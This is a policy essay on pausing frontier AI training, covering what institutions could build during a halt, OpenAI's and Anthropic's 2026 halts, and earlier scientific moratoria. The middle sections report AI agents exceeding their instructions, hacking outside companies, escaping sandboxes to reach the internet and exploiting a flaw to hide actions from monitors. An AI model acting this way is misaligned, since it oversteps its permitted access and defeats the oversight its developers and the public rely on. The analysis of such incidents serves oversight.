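**Incident reporting and liability.** California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used only inside the company. But the Institute for Progress finds that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which one of its internal models reached the open internet and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require a report within 72 hours of a critical safety incident. Congress would still have to pass the bill, and the Department of Commerce would have to handle the confidential risk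 reports that the bill also requires.

Liability law needs a rule on who pays when a model harms someone who never dealt with its developer. A legislature can write that rule quickly, but companies and insurers will not know how it works until courts have decided some cases.

**Defence against cyber and biological attack.** The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months, and that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. It proposes a three-year national effort to find and repair flaws in open-source software, and a separate project to translate insecure code into a safer programming language before 2030. At that rate, attackers' AI would double in capability about seven times during the three-year effort. A worldwide halt would stop this growth while defenders worked. A halt in the United States alone would stop it only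 in American models, and Chinese developers could reach the present frontier in about eight months.

Time is especially valuable for biological defence. The institute argues that attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment in buildings. A pause could therefore slow improvement in the AI that attackers would rely on while defenders kept building. Congress would have to require DNA manufacturers to screen orders, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would run an early-warning network for new pathogens at $80 million a year. The urgency is disputed, because as of mid-2025 the measured help that AI gave novices was not significant.

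A usable plan for job losses would state what level of loss triggers support, what people receive and who pays. National legislatures and labour ministries would have to produce it. Favaro and Clark write that a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one, and they doubt that anyone can predict an economy in which human labour is no longer competitive. A halt in training wouldn't stop companies from replacing workers with existing models. Pacing as the Institute for Progress defines it might speed up that replacement, because it moves resources towards wider use of AI.

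Governments need a staffed line between them for urgent warnings, agreement on which incidents justify a warning, and a forum for negotiating limits. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, which officials expected to hold in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials but kept chip export controls out of the discussion, Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week, the two presidents had agreed to an alert channel and to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

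As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later, they pledged greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

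About six months of diplomacy produced a warning channel with no published rules and some general commitments. Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. That would be useful, but it would not let either country check the other's training runs. The Institute for Progress wants the dialogue to begin discussing verification, but it also recommends much tighter controls on China's access to chips, and these aims are in tension. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Treaty drafts go much further than anything the two governments have announced.

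**Public deliberation.** The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public buy-in a condition for lifting the prohibition it calls for. A legislature could seek that buy-in through hearings or a citizens' assembly that reports which risks people accept and what would justify resuming training. Anthropic has promised to organise conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other companies, and to publish the results, but a developer is poorly placed to host a decision about its own products. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signatory of the employees' letter, argues that the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without the necessary information. Laws requiring companies to disclose what they are doing should therefore come before the deliberation.

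### How long such work takes

Proposed pauses range from a few weeks to ten years or more, and recent legislation gives an idea of what would fit.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act is a fairly light law, and the period from passage to effect is still about eighteen and a half months. If a state passed a similar law with the same timeline on the first day of a six-month pause, training would resume more than a year before the law took effect. A two-year pause would leave about five months to see how the law worked before training resumed.

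The European Union has been slower. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to apply two years later. In 2026 the EU postponed the main group of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. A two-year pause that began when the Act entered into force would have ended 16 months before the main group applied.

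The timetable below is a rough, optimistic estimate based on these cases. It assumes that every responsible body starts on the first day and treats the work as urgent.

| Work item | Possible within six months | Possible within two years | Probably unfinished after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A first chip register; test hardware and prize contests | A pilot data centre with tested meters | An inspection system that rival countries trust |
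| Authority to test and block | Wider use of existing powers; more staff for the testing agency | A statute in effect | A long enough record to show that the agency's judgments are good |
| Incident reporting and liability | A voluntary reporting agreement | A reporting law in effect | Settled case law on liability |
| Cyber and biological defence | Repairs to the most critical known software flaws | DNA screening rules; a working early-warning network | Replacement of insecure code; clean-air equipment in most buildings |
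| Job losses | A written plan with triggers | A funded scheme | Evidence that the scheme can cope with large losses |
| Channels between governments | A staffed alert line with agreed thresholds | Shared testing guidelines | Mutual verification of training |
| Public deliberation | Hearings or one citizens' assembly | National debate, with an election in some countries | Stable public agreement across countries |

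Six months is enough mostly for drafts, staff and first versions. Two years could produce working laws and agencies in one country, but probably not the international verification that the 2026 appeals put first. AI may speed up some of this work, such as repairing software, but it can't speed up all of it. Favaro and Clark note that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates".

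Institutions also need practice. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* contains a list of uses for slower development, one of which is giving independent auditors many opportunities to oversee AI companies. During a complete halt, those auditors would have existing models to practise on but no new training runs, so an agency could finish hiring during the pause and still be inexperienced when training resumed.

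### Whether governments would use the time

A common objection to a pause is that governments would waste it, and there is plenty of evidence for this. The EU gave itself two years to prepare for the high-risk duties, but the technical standards companies needed to comply still weren't ready. A US bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, was still pending when the Institute for Progress recommended it in August 2026. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Even legislators who want action are doubtful. A letter the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September asks AI companies to negotiate a verifiable pacing framework among themselves, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments currently act.

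Supporters of a pause can reply that these governments were under little pressure, and that a deadline or a halt would increase it. Some evidence supports this too. The US–China alert channel went from proposal to agreement in less than a week because the two presidents were about to meet. When the capabilities of new models alarmed US officials, they restricted the models within weeks. New York has paused permits for very large data centres, and the Institute for Progress counts fourteen states considering moratoria.

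But in each case governments either stopped something or announced an agreement, which is quicker than building an institution. The alert channel still had no published threshold almost two months later. The EU did face a deadline, but moved it. None of this directly tests the reply, because no government has yet halted frontier training.

A halt would probably create more pressure than the EU's deadline did, because every month of delay would cost developers money. If training could resume only once a testing agency was working, developers would have a reason to help Congress create one, though they would also have a reason to lobby to drop the condition.

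Governments could weaken the objection before any pause begins by funding CAISI, the chip register and research on verification. None of these requires a halt, and they are cheap compared with stopping frontier training. If Congress won't fund them while training continues, there is less reason to expect it to finish the harder items during a pause.

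## What happened when AI companies halted work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their own frontier training in 2026, although no government stopped any. The halts were short and most work continued, and in November Amodei still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The halts are the closest thing so far to a trial of a pause, because each time the company had to choose what to fix and decide when it had fixed enough.

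### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI had two reasons to stop. In July its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, a danger level in the company's own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, describes what the company halted:

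- Immediately after the hack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then let workloads restart one at a time.
- For two weeks, it stopped RL on the latest models it meant to release.
- It put its largest planned RL run on hold, and the run was still on hold when the post appeared.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its newly secured environments first, so capability research probably waited longer.

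OpenAI described its security work in enough detail for an inspector to check it. The company required stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written code, cut riskier workloads off from the internet, and began using its own models to continuously attack these boundaries. New monitoring covers all RL training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, use tools. Before the hack, some of those runs had no such monitoring. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

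When OpenAI's monitoring raises a top-priority alert, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It announced no comparable rule for a whole training run.

OpenAI was much vaguer about alignment. Before starting the largest run, it wanted to do smaller-scale training and evaluations and "establish more evidence of alignment". It didn't say how much evidence it needed or what kind, so even an outsider with full access to the results could not have told whether there was enough. The run started on 28 August, ten days after the post.

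OpenAI had a clearer basis for ending an earlier, smaller halt. An internal model that worked alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests missed. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what staff had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring. Before the restart, the model had to stop doing what had caused the halt, a requirement that works only for failures someone has already noticed.

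### The September pause and how it ended

OpenAI's next halt was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. Business Day reports that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged.

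OpenAI's pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said it lasted 11 days, so it began on 20 September, five days before the announcement. OpenAI paused training because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, probably a misprint for the 20th.

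The August work should have prevented this kind of failure. OpenAI had said that no single compromise should be enough to let a model reach the internet, but about three weeks after its largest run went ahead, one configuration error made that possible. The company had claimed only to have started putting the new requirements in place, but it had gone ahead with that run before they worked everywhere.

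To test its defences before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, escaped from sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network security, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred frontier training from accessing the internet.

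This is much better evidence than a bare statement of confidence, but it doesn't show that the work was finished. Each flaw the agents found left one fewer to exploit, but also suggested that there might be more. A reviewer would want to know whether the agents were still finding new ways out when the exercise ended. OpenAI concluded only that its testing had turned up no easy way for agents to get online unseen by its monitors. There could still be a route that takes some effort, or one that the monitors would notice.

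A lot therefore depends on the monitors. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

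OpenAI disclosed the restart the next day. By then training had been running for 22 days, twice as long as the pause, and the public had no chance to question the evidence before training resumed.

OpenAI kept its promise, but the promise was easy to keep because it required the company only to add safeguards and feel confident in them, not to make its models behave better. OpenAI had met both conditions by 1 October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that on 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Three days later, OpenAI resumed training its frontier models. These decisions are consistent if better containment makes it safe to keep training a model that sometimes acts without authorisation. They would be harder to defend if OpenAI had promised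 to resume only with evidence of alignment, which it had wanted in August before its largest run.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's first halt was narrower. After reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. At the end of August, in a post about its alignment and security work, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Lower-risk training continued while staff worked on the rest.

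The longer halt had no incident behind it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists the work:

- highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, to make their weights harder to steal
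- repairs to more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems
- in-house replacements for outside software, which Anthropic's model Claude is helping to write
- better RL environments and pretraining data, to improve alignment
- a check on the safety and monitorability of each significant algorithmic advance before Anthropic uses it in training

The algorithmic check matters because research on algorithms continues when a halt covers only large training runs. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.

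The list still leans heavily towards security. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that in September Amodei named four priorities for the time that slower development would gain: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. Mathur's account of the November work includes plenty of operational excellence and some alignment. It doesn't mention interpretability or new evaluation methods, although both would help Anthropic judge whether the next model is safe.

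Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Keeping the run on hold when in doubt is the more cautious default, but the company's satisfaction is a weak condition for ending the delay, because the company wants to train the model and no one else has to be satisfied.

Anthropic kept selling and updating its models, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Scripps News reports that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Global News reports that it had delayed the full internal deployment of one. But according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the hold applied only to some newer models, until Anthropic had better classifiers to catch misuse.

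Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair measure of the commercial sacrifice, but a poor guide to how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that a halt of this kind would delay them by only two to three days.

### The 14-day wait

The same essay announced Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, during which a new frontier model can be used for safety work but not for capability research. Amodei called the wait an experiment that the company might extend, and he wants a law requiring frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Global News saw the gap between the two figures as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals.

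This pause ends after 14 days, and no work has to be finished by then. On day 15, Anthropic may use the model for capability research whatever its safety researchers have found. The researchers wouldn't have much time. If a test of a model working on its own takes three days, they could run four in a row during the pause, compared with 20 to 30 in the period Amodei wants written into law.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the capability level he fears. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 12 weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

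Even these estimates probably overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait for the new one. But a short wait may have some value as practice. Anthropic would have to decide which projects count as capability research and keep a new model away from them, and a stricter law would require it to do the same. Other companies could learn from this only if Anthropic published how it classified projects and how often staff broke the restriction.

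### The government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Only one of the year's halts could be ended by someone other than the company. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models already in use. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the Commerce Department forced the suspension, and Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. The order stopped deployment but not training.

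The government's stated reason was a jailbreak of Fable that it had heard about from Amazon. Zvi writes in *AI #173* that officials called Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down, and that they complained he was not taking the matter seriously enough. Anthropic staff flew to Washington and met officials on the Monday.

It is hard to see what Anthropic could have shown officials. According to Zvi, the jailbreak was a request that Fable fix some code, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could also easily find the weaknesses it found. A programmer securing a product and an attacker looking for a way in can make the same request. If officials had required that Fable never find such weaknesses, Anthropic would have had to remove a skill that its customers need for defence. Fable might have passed on the first day if officials had required only that it be no more dangerous than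 its rivals.

The suspension lasted several weeks. Because it rested on an export control, the government, not Anthropic, had the authority to lift it. That removed the obvious conflict of interest, but the government, as certifier, acted first and considered the evidence afterwards, in private talks. A developer that wanted to avoid the next suspension would have learned more about the need to respond quickly to officials than about what makes a model safe enough to sell.

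### What the companies finished and what outsiders could check

OpenAI's halts were more like stops for repairs than the research pause that most supporters have in mind. The company had agents that could escape, so it made sense to stop running them while engineers fixed the environment. This kind of work can produce real results in a few weeks. But the halts provide little evidence of how long researchers would need to read a model's goals or make alignment training last, because neither company kept work halted until it had done those things.

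The companies' work lists were less precise about alignment than about security. An inspector could check whether a cluster is cut off from the internet or whether an alert reaches staff within 30 minutes. But "more evidence of alignment" is open-ended, and the companies did not say how much would be enough.

In every voluntary halt, the company that wanted to resume also decided whether it could. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Neither commitment specifies what finding would trigger it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would discover that it could not.

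Outsiders could check very little. METR and Redwood found serious flaws when OpenAI let them look, which suggests that outside review is worth having. But OpenAI resumed work before they had verified its repairs. METR also spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic, studying how fast capabilities were improving. Zvi says companies are giving outside evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

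Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The essay also does not say that anyone will check the 14-day wait or log which jobs use a new model. One partial check is that Anthropic disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something. But the prospectus can only support the claim that a delay happened, and investors cannot use it to judge whether the security work is done.

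### The charge of publicity

Tech Trenches considers the announcement marketing. Anthropic had told investors in October that the delay was a risk to its business. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and eleven days later Amodei presented the same delay to the public as a safety measure. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI. The blog lists earlier warnings from Anthropic that came close to a product launch or a fundraising. It argues that the company released its products on schedule and delayed only a training run nobody can see and the release of some newer models.

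The timing is suggestive, but Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone planned it. Anthropic released models so often in 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen near a release. The share price is also weak evidence, because MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that investors saw six weeks as a serious loss.

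Both companies say the halts hurt them competitively. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to Anthropic's launches. He had said in October that holding back its Mythos model from February to June probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". There are few outside estimates of the financial cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but this estimate excludes the delay to its research, which could easily have cost more.

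A company can benefit from announcing a halt and still do useful work during it, so its motive matters less than whether anyone can verify the work. The companies largely agree with their critics on this. Amodei writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and wants legislation that requires outside testing. OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and proposes common conditions for going past each capability threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI required outside approval for its own restarts in 2026.

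| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Main work | Restart test, and who applied it | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A reported jailbreak | All use of both models | Talks with officials | No clear test; the US government | Several weeks | Anthropic released newer versions later in the year |
| OpenAI's RL pause, August | The Hugging Face hack and Astra's possible cyber capabilities | RL on the latest models meant for release | Isolation, monitoring and security tests | Stronger safeguards; OpenAI | Two weeks | RL resumed; another model reached the internet in September |
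| OpenAI's largest RL run, August | The same | One planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | "More evidence of alignment"; OpenAI | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Escape tests by AI agents, and repairs | Confidence in added safeguards; OpenAI | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October; OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October |
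| Anthropic's summer pause | Its models had hacked three organisations | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Alignment and security improvements | Its own judgment; Anthropic | Several weeks for the RL environments | Anthropic reported the halt on 31 August |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | Secure clusters, over 18,000 repairs, staff transfers | Satisfaction with progress; Anthropic | At least six weeks | Start moved to January 2027, or later if progress disappoints |
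| Anthropic's waiting period | Each new model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to make its successors more capable | None required | The date; Anthropic | 14 days | An experiment that Anthropic may lengthen |

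## How earlier moratoria in science and engineering ended

The AI halts of 2026 lasted weeks, and in nearly all of them the company that wanted to resume decided when it could. Halts in other fields have lasted much longer. Biologists stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, the US government stopped funding some virus research in 2014, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and the nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958. The first three ended when someone declared that enough of the work was done. The test moratorium ended because the Soviet Union resumed testing.

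### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1974 they could put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut, and some of them feared that altered bacteria would spread drug resistance or cancer. That July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

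The Berg letter, as it became known, also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to stop the molecules spreading, and write guidelines. It also called for scientists from all over the world to meet early in 1975. The halt was voluntary, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it.

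The letter called for a halt until scientists had better evaluated the hazards of recombinant DNA molecules "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". Scientists could therefore resume without knowing how dangerous the molecules were, provided they could contain them. This second condition turned out to be essential because, as Fredrickson (1991) points out in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, evidence about the hazards would ultimately have to come from the experiments that scientists considered too hazardous to do.

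About 150 scientists chosen by Paul Berg met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They were experts in molecular biology but not necessarily in the hazard. When a British bacteriologist asked the group that had written the longest working paper which of them had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the halt, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

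The participants knew little more about the hazards than before, but the meeting produced a plan for containment. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted working only with bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Shortly before lunch Berg called a vote on the organisers' whole statement. Four or five people opposed it, including one who protested that he had not seen the wording.

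Two pressures helped the scientists finish on time. On the first day, David Baltimore told them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and government controls that might follow. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) relaxed the halt on recombinant DNA experiments but did not end it. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment, with the strictest protection at the start. They kept some experiments on hold, including any that used DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. They also conceded that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and that molecular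 biologists do not generally study such questions.

NIH's new committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the conference, and NIH (1976) acknowledged that they were stricter than what the scientists had recommended. The research on hazards took longer. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, experts at a workshop in June 1977 agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH loosened the rules substantially in December 1978, but it did not issue a plan for a risk-assessment programme until 1979. The halt had lasted about seven months, so scientists did most of the work on its list after it ended.

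The technical judgement held up. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. The library is part of NIH, and Fredrickson was the NIH director who issued the guidelines, so neither is a neutral source, but the absence of an epidemic is not in dispute. Fredrickson thinks this outcome should not count in the conference's favour, because nobody there could have known it in advance. A better defence of the decision is that strict containment would have limited the damage if the scientists had been wrong.

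Their authority to make the decision held up less well. An activist group, Science for the People, had asked the conference to continue the halt until the public could take part, but the participants never formally discussed its letter. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called its own six-month halt to the higher-containment experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the question. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and no member knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions. Talbot counts sixteen bills on the subject in Congress in 1977 alone. None reached the floor of either chamber, so no national law ever made the guidelines binding on private industry.

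Some scholars therefore reject Asilomar as a model. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* calls the version scientists remember a "mythic construct". In an essay excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility*, the historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut argues that this way of handling risk can win public acquiescence in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust. NIH seems to have accepted part of the criticism as early as 1978, when it enlarged its committee, which had been made up almost entirely of scientists, to 25 voting members and reserved at least six places for people with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment.

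### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, for instance by making a virus spread more easily between mammals. In October 2014, after safety incidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, according to Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on 'gain-of-function' studies*.

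The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy on the research after broad deliberation. This condition did not require anyone to find that the experiments were safe or that their benefits exceeded their risks. Officials can always meet such a condition eventually, which protects researchers from an endless halt, but meeting it proves only that the government has settled on a policy.

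NIH commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, drew on the assessment in its May 2016 recommendations, which concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not adopt a framework for reviewing proposals until December 2017. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the halt the same day, 38 months after it began.

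The framework replaced one decision about a whole field with separate decisions about each project. According to HHS, the agency that wants to fund a project first judges whether the work can reasonably be anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. If so, the agency must refer the proposal to an HHS review group. Relying on the funder is a weakness, because a dangerous project gets the extra review only if the funder recognises the danger. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised HHS for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the framework on the day the pause ended, but that some still wanted to know how researchers could responsibly publish their findings.

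The settlement lasted less than eight years. In May 2025, just before a broader oversight policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the new policy, but the office missed the early September deadline. Because the halt was the default, the delay prolonged it, and researchers who had done nothing wrong could not end it.

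### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–21

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia that killed 346 people. Of the four pauses, this one had the most clearly defined work to complete. Investigators traced both crashes to MCAS, flight-control software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document on the US Senate Commerce Committee's website, summarises the FAA's list of seven safety issues, of which three were in MCAS, three were elsewhere in the design and one was in maintenance.

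Boeing made changes to the 737 MAX, and the FAA reviewed them. Steve Dickson, the agency's head, flew the aircraft in a September 2020 test, and on 18 November he signed the order lifting the grounding. The grounding had lasted twenty months, although the faults were known and the regulator had decades of experience.

After the order, airlines still had to complete the required repairs and train their pilots under FAA-approved programmes before returning the aircraft to service. The agency also kept for itself the power to certify each new 737 MAX that Boeing had built during the grounding, and promised to inspect every one in person, according to an FAA timeline (2020).

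The FAA had good reason not to leave this to Boeing. It had approved the original design under a system that delegates some certification work to the manufacturer's employees. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) cites a report's finding that pressure over schedules, costs and production at Boeing had further compromised safety.

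Other countries' regulators normally rely heavily on the FAA's judgement of an American aircraft, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) carried out its own extended design review of the 737 MAX. EASA published its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA's decision. Canada also cleared the aircraft that month, but China waited until December. Each regulator controlled its own airspace, so none could force another to accept its finding, and Boeing had to satisfy each one separately.

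The MCAS repair appears to have held up. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without bolts meant to hold the panel. The FAA's 2020 decision had covered a list of design faults and barely addressed whether Boeing could build aircraft properly. FlightGlobal's *Questions remain after the Boeing 737 Max's ungrounding* had warned at the time that Boeing and the FAA still had soul-searching to do.

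### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a system to detect nuclear tests was technically feasible. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend US testing for a year while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. The moratorium began that autumn without inspectors or a treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted different kinds of pause in nuclear testing. Alexander Akalovsky, a US diplomat, recalls in an ADST oral history (2016) that earlier American proposals were to stop for a year and see how things went. The Soviet government had pushed for a permanent ban, though Akalovsky doubts that it really wanted one. Inspection was the main obstacle in the talks. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet leaders feared that inspectors on their territory would discover how far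 they had exaggerated the size of their nuclear arsenal.

The treaty was still not close when the year was nearly up. Time magazine reported in 1959 that the United States and Britain extended their suspensions by two months, to the end of December, and that the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did. At the end of December, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but said he would give notice first. After that, the halt had no end date or exit condition. It continued only because neither government wanted to be blamed for ending it.

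The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and tested the next day. President Kennedy ordered a return to underground testing within the week. By the end of October the Soviet Union had fired a bomb of about fifty megatons, the largest ever tested. Soviet engineers had almost certainly begun preparing these tests before September, so weapons work must have continued while testing was paused.

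*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) attributes the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, public alarm about the new fallout then helped revive the negotiations. The moratorium was meant to give diplomats time to agree on a test ban, but they completed only a partial one, in 1963, two years after the moratorium ended. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, which are the hardest to detect from abroad, so the parties no longer had to settle their dispute over inspections.

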